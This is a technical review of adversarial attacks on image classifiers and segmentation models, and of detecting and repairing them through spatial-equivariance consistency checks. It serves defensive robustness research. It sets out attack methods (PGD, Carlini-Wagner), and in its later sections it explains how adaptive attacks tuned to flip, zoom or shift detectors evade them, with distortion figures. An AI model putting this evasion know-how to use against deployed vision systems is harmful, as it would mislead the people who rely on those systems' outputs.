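# Spatial equivariance as a consistency check for detecting and repairing adversarial attacks on image classifiers and segmentation models

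## Adversarial attacks on image models, and what equivariance means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes and adds to an image to make a model give a wrong output. To a person, the changed image often looks the same as the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification, in 2013 work. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes the most widely studied family as adversarial training, which changes how the model learns. Other defences leave the model unchanged and either flag suspicious images or clean them before the model processes them.

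Spatial equivariance offers a way to detect and repair adversarial attacks. Suppose a model labels every pixel of a street photograph and then of its mirror image. Mirroring the second labelling back should give the first. The two labellings mostly agree on ordinary photographs but often disagree on attacked ones. Disagreement can therefore expose an attack, and changing the image until the labellings agree can sometimes recover the correct labelling.

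### What the models output

An image x enters a model as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. A classifier turns that list into one score for each class. Carlini and Wagner write these raw scores, or logits, as Z(x). The softmax function converts them into F(x), positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people treat as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the largest number. Research in this field often uses CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 classes.

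A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image and outputs the result as a map. The usual score for such a map is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the predicted and the true map assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and mIoU is the average of these values over the classes.

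During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the model's output is. For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability the model assigns to the correct class shrinks. A segmentation model uses the same loss at each pixel.

### How an attack works

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

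maximise L(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The condition on the right, the norm bound, keeps the change small. Papers use different norms to measure its size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is the number of altered pixels. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ bound of 8/255, so each pixel value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

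The simplest way to attack is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and to move every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, in the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L)).

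Here α is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each value, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the bound back within it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 2 and a bound of 8, so a pixel value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 120 and the gradient stays positive, four steps take it to 128 and the projection cancels the fifth.

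PGD might miss a much better perturbation elsewhere within the bound. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The perturbations it found were distinct, but their losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this experimental evidence, they conjectured but did not prove that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. According to *SORA* (2026), PGD is still widely regarded as a strong gradient-based attack for both training and evaluation.

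An undefended model has almost no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy fell from 95.01% to 0.00% under 20 steps of PGD. Segmentation models do about as badly. In *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2022), which uses equivariance to repair attacked images, an ordinary segmentation network's score on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving scenes, fell from 58.29 mIoU to 1.31 under PGD.

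The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the greatest damage, whereas Carlini and Wagner fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation. For a chosen wrong class t, their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f depends on the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of t. The term stops falling once t leads by a margin κ, which the attacker sets. With κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the wrong class, and a larger κ pushes it further in. The constant c balances the two terms, and a binary search finds a suitable value, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value tried. The attack was slow but precise. It succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

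The margin matters for any check based on transformations. An image just across the boundary may well return to its correct class after a flip or a slight resize, but one with a large margin is less likely to, so a detector that catches the first kind isn't necessarily reliable. The label "CW" in a results table can refer to different attacks. Mądry and colleagues, for example, use it for PGD run on Carlini and Wagner's loss, with a fixed bound and no search for the smallest change.

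Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. For a segmentation model, the target can be an entire false segmentation map. Attackers differ in what they know about the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's architecture, weights and gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

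### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training process. Mądry and colleagues express it as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ max L(F(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed versions. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. This was a large improvement over no adversarial training, but they called it "still far from satisfactory".

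The first drawback of adversarial training is the computation it needs. Every PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so Shafahi and colleagues estimate that training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training against seven-step PGD took 5,418. Their own method reuses gradients already computed during training, which cut the time to about 785 minutes with similar robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal training iteration.

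More recent work has reduced this computation but not eliminated it. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out that PGD steps must run one after another, because each needs the perturbation from the previous step. Its proposed substitute takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, which it describes as a constant-factor saving. *Generalist++* (2025) still attributes the limited use of adversarial training on large datasets to the computation required, and it reduces the attack from ten steps to three for its own ImageNet runs.

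The second drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary counterparts. The robust models were on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, where those were available, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ bound reached 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks.

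Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes, fitted formulas to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. In a small study, people's answers also matched the original labels for around 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Those images came from attacks on a highly robust network, which tend to produce changes that people can recognise. Even so, the finding complicates the idea of recovering "the correct output", since the original label arguably no longer applies to such images.

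*Robust Perception through Equivariance* also argues that training can only prepare a model for attacks that someone anticipated. It proposes defending the model at inference time, when the image arrives, which requires a property that correct outputs have and attacked outputs lack.

### Equivariance and invariance

Let g be a transformation of the image, such as a horizontal flip, and let g⁻¹ be the transformation that undoes it. A model F is equivariant under g if

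F(x) = g⁻¹(F(g(x))).

The right-hand side reads from the inside out: transform the image, run the model, then undo the transformation on the output. A model is invariant under g if

F(x) = F(g(x)),

so that transforming the image leaves the output as it was.

In a street scene with a car on the left and a person on the right, one row of the correct segmentation map might read car, road, road, person. Flipping the image reverses the correct row to person, road, road, car, and flipping that row back gives the original. The map has to move with the image, and a segmentation model that was invariant under flips would label the person as a car. A classifier that answers "street" should give the same answer for the flipped photograph, because the scene is still a street. A class label has no left or right, so undoing the flip on the output does nothing, and the equivariance formula reduces to the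 invariance formula.

The check only works if the transformation preserves the meaning of the image. A mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right", and a 6 rotated 180 degrees becomes a 9. The designer therefore has to choose transformations that preserve what matters for the task.

In the same definition, F can also be an intermediate layer of a network, whose output is a grid of features instead of labels. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* uses equivariance at this level rather than invariance, because invariance discards all information about the transformation, including positions that the final task may need.

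### Why ordinary networks are only approximately equivariant

Most image models are built from convolutions. A convolution slides one small grid of weights over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so shifting the image shifts the result by the same amount. A network made only of convolutions would be exactly equivariant under shifts if images had no borders.

Many layers break exact shift equivariance by striding, which means keeping only every second position to save computation. If a layer keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 in a row of eight, a bright dot at position 2 stays in the output, but a shift of one pixel moves it to position 3, which the layer skips. In real networks the filters overlap, so the shift usually changes the dot's strength instead of removing it. A network that halves its resolution five times, as the common ResNet-50 does, is exactly equivariant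 only under shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, and then only away from the borders. Layers pad the borders with zeros, so an object near the border produces different features from the same object in the middle.

Interpolation is a problem for rotations and resizing. The pixels of an image rotated by 10 degrees do not line up with the original grid, so software fills the new grid with weighted averages, and rotating back does not restore the lost detail. Shrinking an image to 0.3 of its width and height leaves 9% of the pixels. When rotation or enlargement pushes parts of the scene out of the frame, only the region common to both versions can be compared.

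A horizontal flip avoids all of this because every pixel lands exactly on another pixel. However, convolution does not commute with flips. A filter with weights −1, 0, 1 responds positively to an edge that goes from dark to bright and negatively to its mirror image. To treat both edges alike, the network needs a second, mirrored filter, and later layers have to use the two filters in the same way. Ordinary networks mostly learn this from data. Mądry and colleagues, like many others, trained with randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images. Networks learn to tolerate rotation and scaling in a similar way, but far from completely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), citing earlier work, lists shifts and rotations among the natural changes that still mislead state-of-the-art models.

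The check depends on this imperfection. If a network were exactly equivariant for every possible input, as some architectures are by design for certain transformations, the formula would hold for attacked images too, and comparing the two outputs would not reveal the attack. But according to *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, learned equivariance holds for images from the same distribution as the training data, and adversarial perturbations often break it. A plausible reason is that the attacker optimizes the loss only on the unflipped image, so the perturbation need not have the same effect after a flip, which reverses its pattern relative to the network's filters.

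### Detection and repair

A detector measures the agreement between the outputs with a single consistency score and raises an alarm when the score is too low. Because the outputs for clean images do not agree perfectly either, any threshold will produce some false alarms and some misses. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

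Repair goes further and changes the suspect image itself, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* runs the attacker's method, PGD, on the image again, but the steps now increase the agreement between the transformed copies, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. The procedure does not use the correct label, which is unknown at this point, so a repair can produce an output that is consistent but still wrong.

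How well either method works depends on what the attacker knows. A standard attack targets only the undefended model, while an adaptive attack takes the whole defence into account, and defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Shafahi and colleagues report that attacks published in 2018 broke a suite of supposedly robust defences, and that adversarial training was among the few to survive. The obvious adaptive attack against an equivariance check adds a second term to the objective, which rewards perturbations that fool the model consistently across transformed copies of the image. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* argues that this makes the attack harder, because passing the check uses up some of the perturbation budget that would otherwise go to fooling the model.

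## Measuring whether a prediction survives a transformation

The consistency score in *Robust Perception through Equivariance* uses eight transformed copies of the image: four resized to between 0.3 and 2 times the original size, two rotated by up to 15 degrees, one flipped horizontally and one with altered colours.

### From image to score

Suppose the transformation doubles the width and height of a street photograph and crops the result to the original frame, leaving only the central quarter of the scene. The same model outputs a map for this copy. The software then shrinks that map to half its width and height and lays it over the centre of the original image's map, so that each position refers to the same point in the scene. The other three quarters of the original map have no counterpart, so *Robust Perception through Equivariance* leaves them out of the comparison. Filling the gap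 with zeros would create disagreement even if the model were perfectly equivariant.

When the output is a map of class labels, any resizing needed to undo the transformation should use the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the closest label. Software usually averages neighbouring values instead, which makes sense for features and probabilities but not for labels. If class 3 is a car and class 7 is a person, their average is class 5, which might be a tree. Colour changes don't move anything in the image, so they don't need to be undone in the output.

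The score itself is

S(x) = Σᵢ cos( gᵢ⁻¹(F(gᵢ(x))), F(x) ), for i = 1, …, K,

where K is the number of transformations and F is the network up to a layer of features, before the final step that turns features into labels. The cosine of two lists of numbers is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The features (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. The features (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, because the cosine ignores overall size.

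With eight transformations the sum could reach 8, but *Robust Perception through Equivariance* reports only values below 1, which are presumably averages. The paper's appendix also uses a different score, the variance of the outputs across the transformed copies, where a higher number means less agreement. Both scores use every position in the map, so a feature map of 100 by 100 positions provides 10,000 comparisons per transformation, rather than the one that a single class label provides.

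### A two-pixel example

In this two-pixel example, the model is F(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, a positive output is correct, and the flip swaps the pixels. The model outputs 2 for the clean image (1, 1) both before and after the flip because the two pixels are equal.

An attacker may now change each pixel by at most 0.6. The gradient of F is (3, −1), so the most damaging change lowers x₁ by 0.6 and raises x₂ by 0.6. The attacked image is (0.4, 1.6), and its output is 3 × 0.4 − 1.6 = −0.4, which is wrong. The flipped copy is (1.6, 0.4), and its output is 3 × 1.6 − 0.4 = 4.4. The perturbation lowers the output by 2.4 in the original view and raises it by 2.4 in the flipped view, because the swap pairs each change with the other pixel's weight. The two outputs now have opposite signs, so their cosine, which depends only on the signs for single numbers, falls from 1 to −1.

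Starting from (1, 1), an attack can fool the unflipped view alone by changing each pixel by just over 0.5, but fooling both views takes a larger change. The two outputs, 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₂ − x₁, add up to 2(x₁ + x₂), so both can be negative only if x₁ + x₂ is negative. That requires changing at least one pixel by more than 1.

This example overstates how well the defence works, because the model's two weights have opposite signs. If the model were F(x) = x₁ + x₂, every attack would change the output equally in both views, and the check would never detect one. The symmetric clean image also favours the defence, because both of its views give the same output. For the clean image (1, 0.5), the original model gives 2.5 in one view and 0.5 in the other, even without an attack.

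### Features, probabilities or labels

That last difference counts as disagreement only if the score compares raw outputs, because both outputs are positive and so give the same predicted label.

*AEGIS* (2026), a detector for vision sensors, includes a score that measures the fraction of transformed copies whose predicted class differs from the majority. If five of eight copies agree, the score is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. The score uses only the predicted labels, so it can be computed without any other model output, but it ignores confidence. With two classes, the probability of the correct class can drop from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label, and a trivial change can flip a label that was nearly tied.

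Comparing probabilities avoids this problem. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compares them using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Comparing probabilities still misses some changes, because the softmax function compresses large differences between logits. For example, logits of (10, 0) and (20, 0) both give the first class a probability above 0.9999.

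Features retain more of this information, and *AEGIS* adds the cosine similarity of features from an early and a middle layer to its label scores. But features can change without affecting the answer. A deeper problem is that undoing a flip restores each feature's position but not its value. For example, if the edge filter −1, 0, 1 is applied to a flipped image and the resulting map is flipped back, that map is exactly the negative of the original map. Their cosine similarity is −1, the worst possible score, although the two maps contain the same information.

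*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) demonstrated this by running a similar edge filter on all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels, before and after rotation. A half turn changed only the sign of the output, so each output could be determined from the other. A measure that compares the two outputs without allowing for the sign change would still give a large error. Part of a low feature score on a clean image may therefore come from the way the network stores information rather than from instability in its answer.

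Schlesinger and colleagues tested a common measure of equivariance error on networks that process point clouds. It gave an error of 0.25 for an untrained network and 1.00 for a network that was exactly equivariant by construction. The measure assumed the wrong output transformation for the equivariant network, while the untrained network's features hardly depended on the input. Cosine similarity can also be misleading, because features that never change always score 1.

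### Disagreement on clean images

The disagreement on clean images sets a floor, and an attack only stands out if it causes noticeably more.

Interpolation contributes to the floor even before a model is involved. Shifting the row 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right by averaging neighbours gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting it back the same way gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. A model that copies its input is perfectly equivariant, but it would score about 0.82 on this row instead of 1.

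How much this matters depends on the image and the measure. Schlesinger and colleagues compared the raw pixels of 128 handwritten-digit images with those of rotated copies, without a network. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether images that resemble each other before a transformation also do so afterwards. The error was exactly zero at quarter turns, where every pixel lands on another pixel, and 0.00011 to 0.00013 at the other angles they tested, but it vanished at those angles too when they used a finer grid.

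That floor is tiny, but CKA is a lenient measure. Comparing outputs directly at the same angles gave errors two to three orders of magnitude larger. CKA also needs a set of images, so unlike the cosine, it cannot score a single suspect image.

The network adds its own error through aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false coarse detail. A stride of 2 keeps every second value, so it turns the striped row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1, 1, 1, or into 0, 0, 0, 0 if the stripes move by one pixel. Smoothing before discarding values reduces the problem. In an experiment by Schlesinger and colleagues, discarding values without smoothing raised the equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, while smoothing beforehand reduced it to 0.153.

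*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) traced equivariance error through pretrained classifiers layer by layer. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and the non-linear functions between layers. In vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, the largest contribution came from the initial conversion into patches. The breakdown for one common convolutional network was almost identical for shifts, rotations and scaling, which suggests that aliasing is a shared cause. Gruver and colleagues also warn that tests using only whole-pixel shifts miss the errors from non-linear functions.

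The floor therefore varies from model to model. Across 410 classifiers, Gruver and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, and that convolutional networks had no significant advantage over transformers of equal accuracy. Design choices such as positional encodings, the numbers many transformers add to mark where each patch lies, also affect the floor. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) reports that an image classifier became substantially more sensitive to adversarially chosen shifts when it kept these encodings after training. The floor can be high even for small movements. In *Restore Translation Using Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023), shifts of at most three pixels along each axis cut one classifier's accuracy by more than 11% on CIFAR-10 and another's by more than 59% on handwritten digits.

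The choice of transformation is a compromise. Liu and colleagues require that it significantly change the prediction for an attacked image but not for a clean one. A quarter turn of a square image needs no interpolation, but driving datasets contain no streets in that orientation, and *Robust Perception through Equivariance* notes that segmentation models are not equivariant under large rotations even on clean data. A 10-degree rotation blurs the image slightly but keeps it closer to what the model has learned. A horizontal flip needs no interpolation and, in most street scenes, produces an image that still resembles the training data.

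### Scores on clean and attacked images

*Robust Perception through Equivariance* reports the average feature-space score for clean and attacked images on three segmentation datasets (Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and COCO) and one classification dataset (ImageNet). The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Dataset | Clean images | Attacked images | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes | 0.694 | 0.448 | 0.246 |
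| PASCAL VOC | 0.900 | 0.642 | 0.258 |
| COCO | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.127 |
| ImageNet | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.001 |

The attacks clearly lowered the score on the three segmentation datasets, but scores are not comparable between datasets. A threshold of 0.75 would pass the average attacked COCO image and reject the average clean Cityscapes image. Anyone using such a score has to calibrate it for the model and the kind of images it will process.

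The scores show practically no difference on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that attacks corrupt equivariance. The paper does not identify the model used for each score, but the ImageNet scores probably come from its only ImageNet classifier, which is adversarially trained.

If so, adversarial training is a likely reason for the missing gap. Training on attacked images makes a network respond less to small perturbations, and the attack was only partly successful. PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy from 51.5% to 26.5%, while the ordinary Cityscapes model lost nearly all of its mIoU. Adversarial training may not be the whole explanation, since the paper also tests an adversarially trained Cityscapes model and does not specify which of the two Cityscapes models it scored.

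The classifier's clean score of 0.539 is the lowest of the four, so its features disagree considerably even before any attack. Its task may also contribute to this. A classifier has to give the same label when an object moves, but ordinary training does not require its feature map to move with the object. A segmentation model has to place each label correctly, which ties its features more closely to positions in the image. Scoring an ordinary ImageNet classifier would help separate the effect of the task from that of adversarial training, but the paper does not report this measurement.

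The equal averages on ImageNet give no reason to expect that a simple threshold on the score would detect attacks there. The score may still be useful, since attacks could raise it for some images and lower it for others, and optimising it did improve this classifier's accuracy under attack.

### Why attacks break the agreement

Researchers have not settled why attacks lower consistency. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025), which studies networks with built-in equivariance, calls the relationship between equivariance and adversarial robustness "underexplored".

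One explanation is that the perturbation fits a single alignment of pixels, and a flip or shift pairs its changes with different weights, as in the two-pixel example. Flips give the cleanest evidence because they preserve every pixel value and only mirror the neighbours around each point, so if a flip alone breaks the agreement, blurring and missing surroundings can't be the cause. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* found that flips alone could guide a partly successful repair, which suggests that attacks disturb agreement under flips.

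Rotation and resizing can also weaken the perturbation itself. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that high-frequency patterns play a key role in adversarial examples. If a perturbation alternates between +4 and −4 from one pixel to the next, a half-pixel shift with averaging reduces it to zero but hardly changes a smooth road surface. This would explain why attacked images are more sensitive to transformations than clean ones, which Liu and colleagues describe as the key observation behind this family of detectors. Yet they found that no single transformation detects every kind of attack, so some attacks must depend less on exact pixel alignment than others.

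Another explanation is that a segmentation model labels each pixel using a wide area around it, so an attacker can change the label of a car partly by altering the road beside it. Cropping or zooming removes some of that area, and the remaining perturbation may no longer be enough to change the label. Detectors that measure the mIoU between overlapping patches rely on this idea.

The evidence for the context explanation is less direct. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* found resizing even more useful than flipping for repair, and resizing changes how much of the scene the model can use for each label. But resizing also interpolates the image and moves its pixels relative to the filters, so this result does not isolate the effect of context. A better test, which the paper does not include, would crop the image by a multiple of the network's total stride. Away from the new borders, this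 would remove distant surroundings but keep the pixels aligned with the network's sampling grid.

Predictions on attacked images may also be less consistent because the images are unfamiliar to the model. Gruver and colleagues found that classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images very different from their training data. That comparison did not include attacked images, so applying the finding to attacks is conjecture.

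The appendix of *Robust Perception through Equivariance* applies the variance score to 15 kinds of natural corruption, including snow, fog and motion blur. On Cityscapes, the score separated corrupted images from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 for 14 of them and 0.77 for elastic distortion, even though the corruptions were not optimised for a particular alignment of pixels or a particular context. A low score alone therefore cannot distinguish a foggy or blurred image from an attacked one.

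## Detecting attacks on image classifiers

A consistency check has far fewer numbers to compare for a classifier than for a segmentation model. Still, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich found in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) that a single flipped copy of the image can be enough to detect an attack that was not designed to evade the check.

### One flipped copy

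The detector runs the classifier on an image x and on a transformed copy t(x), usually the horizontal flip, and compares the two lists of probabilities directly. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(x) = Σ F_c(x) · ln( F_c(x) / F_c(t(x)) ),

where F_c is the probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. If D(x) exceeds a threshold τ, the detector rejects the image. The check takes one extra run of the classifier and requires neither retraining nor access to the weights.

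Bahat and colleagues first tested it against untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on the classifier alone, with the margin κ set to 0. These are the AUROC values for three transformations:

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizontal flip | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| Zoom by 1.05 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.964 |
| Gamma correction | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.941 |

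Gamma correction, which changes brightness without moving any pixels, did slightly worse than the two spatial transformations on all three classifiers. Averaging the divergence over several transformations, or taking the largest value, performed about as well as using a single transformation.

A larger margin κ, which pushes the image further into the wrong class, did not help the attacker much against the flip detector. On ImageNet, raising κ from 0 to 8 hardly changed the size of the perturbation but badly weakened two other detectors. One thresholds the highest class probability, and the other runs the classifier dozens of times with random units switched off. On CIFAR-10, both fell to chance level or below as κ rose, while the flip detector continued to work. The first detector weakens because a more confident attack raises the probability it thresholds. A more confident attack also increases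 the KL divergence, as long as the classifier is not equally confident in the wrong class on the flipped copy.

Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with flipped images, as is common practice, and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the detector rejected errors. They explain that training rewards the correct class on each version separately but never requires the two outputs for one image to agree. A classifier can therefore learn to label both versions of a training image as a cat without becoming consistent on images it has never seen.

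The results depend heavily on the attack. Bahat and colleagues gave no detailed results for PGD because they found it much weaker than Carlini-Wagner and easy to detect. Liu and colleagues found the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, harder to detect than Carlini-Wagner. On an ImageNet classifier, their flip test caught 99% of Carlini-Wagner images but only 41% of BIM images, and it wrongly flagged 12% of clean ones. Although most BIM images fell below the detection threshold of 0.13, their average divergence was 0.82, so a minority with very large scores must have pulled up the average.

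This is probably because the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps its perturbation as small as possible, while BIM can use the whole bound. The bound in this test was 0.1, or about 25 levels on a scale from 0 to 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Perturbations that large can more easily keep working after the image is flipped. Near-perfect detection of Carlini-Wagner images is therefore weak evidence that the detector will catch other attacks, even when the attacker knows nothing about it.

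### Attackers who know about the flip test

No detector can stop an attacker who can change an image without limit, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Bahat and colleagues therefore asked how visible the changes must be to evade detection.

They merged the classifier and the detector into one model with an extra class, "adversarial", which the model predicts whenever D(x) exceeds τ. A targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on this model has to both make it predict the chosen wrong class and keep the divergence under the threshold. The threshold allowed 1% false alarms, and the distortion figures are averages over 250 ImageNet images. The L2 figure is an average per pixel instead of the length of the whole change, and both norms use a scale from 0 to 255.

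An attack that ignored the flip detector got past it in 2% of cases, with an L2 distortion of 0.75 and an L∞ distortion of 12.39. The adaptive attack did much better:

| Transformation | Softmax temperature | Attacks that got through | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flip | 1 | 100% | 1.64 | 18.48 |
| Zoom by 1.03 | 1 | 97% | 1.71 | 20.15 |
| Small shift | 1 | 93% | 1.20 | 16.32 |
| Flip | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51.45 |
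| Zoom by 1.03 | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 | 47.50 |
| Small shift | 0.15 | 84% | 4.17 | 31.79 |

At the ordinary temperature of 1, the attacker evaded the detector almost every time by roughly doubling the distortion, which was still imperceptible. At a low temperature, nearly half the attacks on the flip detector failed, and the successful ones needed about ten times the distortion of the unaware attack. Bahat and colleagues show examples in which the changes are plainly visible. The small shift gave the least protection, perhaps because a slightly shifted image overlaps almost entirely with the original, whereas a flip pairs nearly every part of the perturbation with different weights.

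### Why the temperature matters

The temperature T is a number that divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

F_c(x) = exp(Z_c(x)/T) / Σ exp(Z_k(x)/T).

Lowering T widens the lead of the top class. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for an attacked image and (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) for its flipped copy. At a temperature of 1, the divergence is

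0.70 ln(0.70/0.30) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.60) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ 0.59 − 0.22 + 0 = 0.37 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. At a temperature of 0.15, the exponent 1/T is about 6.7. The first list becomes roughly (0.9998, 0.0002, 0.0000) and the second (0.0097, 0.9902, 0.0000). The first term now dominates, and the divergence is about ln(0.9998/0.0097), or 4.6 nats.

The larger divergence at low temperature doesn't by itself make attacks easier to detect, because the scores of clean images, and therefore the threshold, also change with temperature. Lowering the temperature helps because it separates changes in the top class from harmless differences. If the flipped copy had given (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), both views would have favoured the same class, and the divergence would have fallen from 0.027 nats at a temperature of 1 to 0.009 at 0.15. A change in the top class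 scores about 14 times as high as this harmless difference at a temperature of 1, and over 500 times as high at 0.15.

At the ordinary temperature, an attack can therefore evade detection even when the two views favour different classes, if the probabilities are close. At the low temperature, the wrong class must have the highest probability, or very nearly the highest, in both views. Bahat and colleagues similarly explain that a low temperature concentrates the comparison on the few top classes.

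Part of the protection could come from the softmax function pushing probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Small changes to the image then hardly move the probabilities, and some of the gradients that the attack relies on become tiny. An attacker might avoid this by optimising an image against a version of the detector with a higher softmax temperature, then submitting it to the real detector. The failure rate of a single attack therefore cannot show whether consistent perturbations are rare or just hard for that attack to find.

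The visible distortion also depended on the attacker targeting a particular wrong class. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, the adaptive attack needed an L2 distortion of only 1.4 and an L∞ distortion of 19.5, which people do not easily notice. Bahat and colleagues consider this case less interesting, because ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as related breeds of dog, and confusing two of them is a mild error. That is fair for ImageNet, but in an application with few, very different classes, an untargeted error could be serious, and these results don't show how much distortion that would take.

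### Tracking one label through many transformations

The KL divergence uses the whole list of probabilities, but a simpler test tracks only the label that the classifier gave the original image. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) takes this idea from metamorphic testing, a method for testing software whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. For example, the classifier should still label a ship as a ship after the image is rotated.

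They found that comparing just two outputs was too unreliable. Their detector instead makes 60 copies of the image with gradually increasing rotation, shear, shrinking or shift, and records how much the probability of the original label changes for each copy. It raises an alarm if any of the 60 changes exceeds the average for clean images by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

The test used a classifier for 15 maritime ImageNet categories, including submarine, lifeboat and container ship. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. Rotating the images by half a degree changed the probability of the original label by an average of 0.5 percentage points for clean images and 32.9 points for attacked ones. In one case, the probability of "submarine" dropped from about 73% to 13%, and the label became "carrier ship".

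Shifts worked best, exposing 93.7% of the attacked images with no false alarms on clean ones. Rotation exposed 79.3%, with 3% false alarms. The absence of false alarms for shifts is hard to reconcile with the calibration data. For the smallest shift, the average and standard deviation put the cutoff at about 11.4 percentage points, but the largest change on a clean image was 74.8 points. Checking an image against a cutoff sixty times should also produce more false alarms than checking it once.

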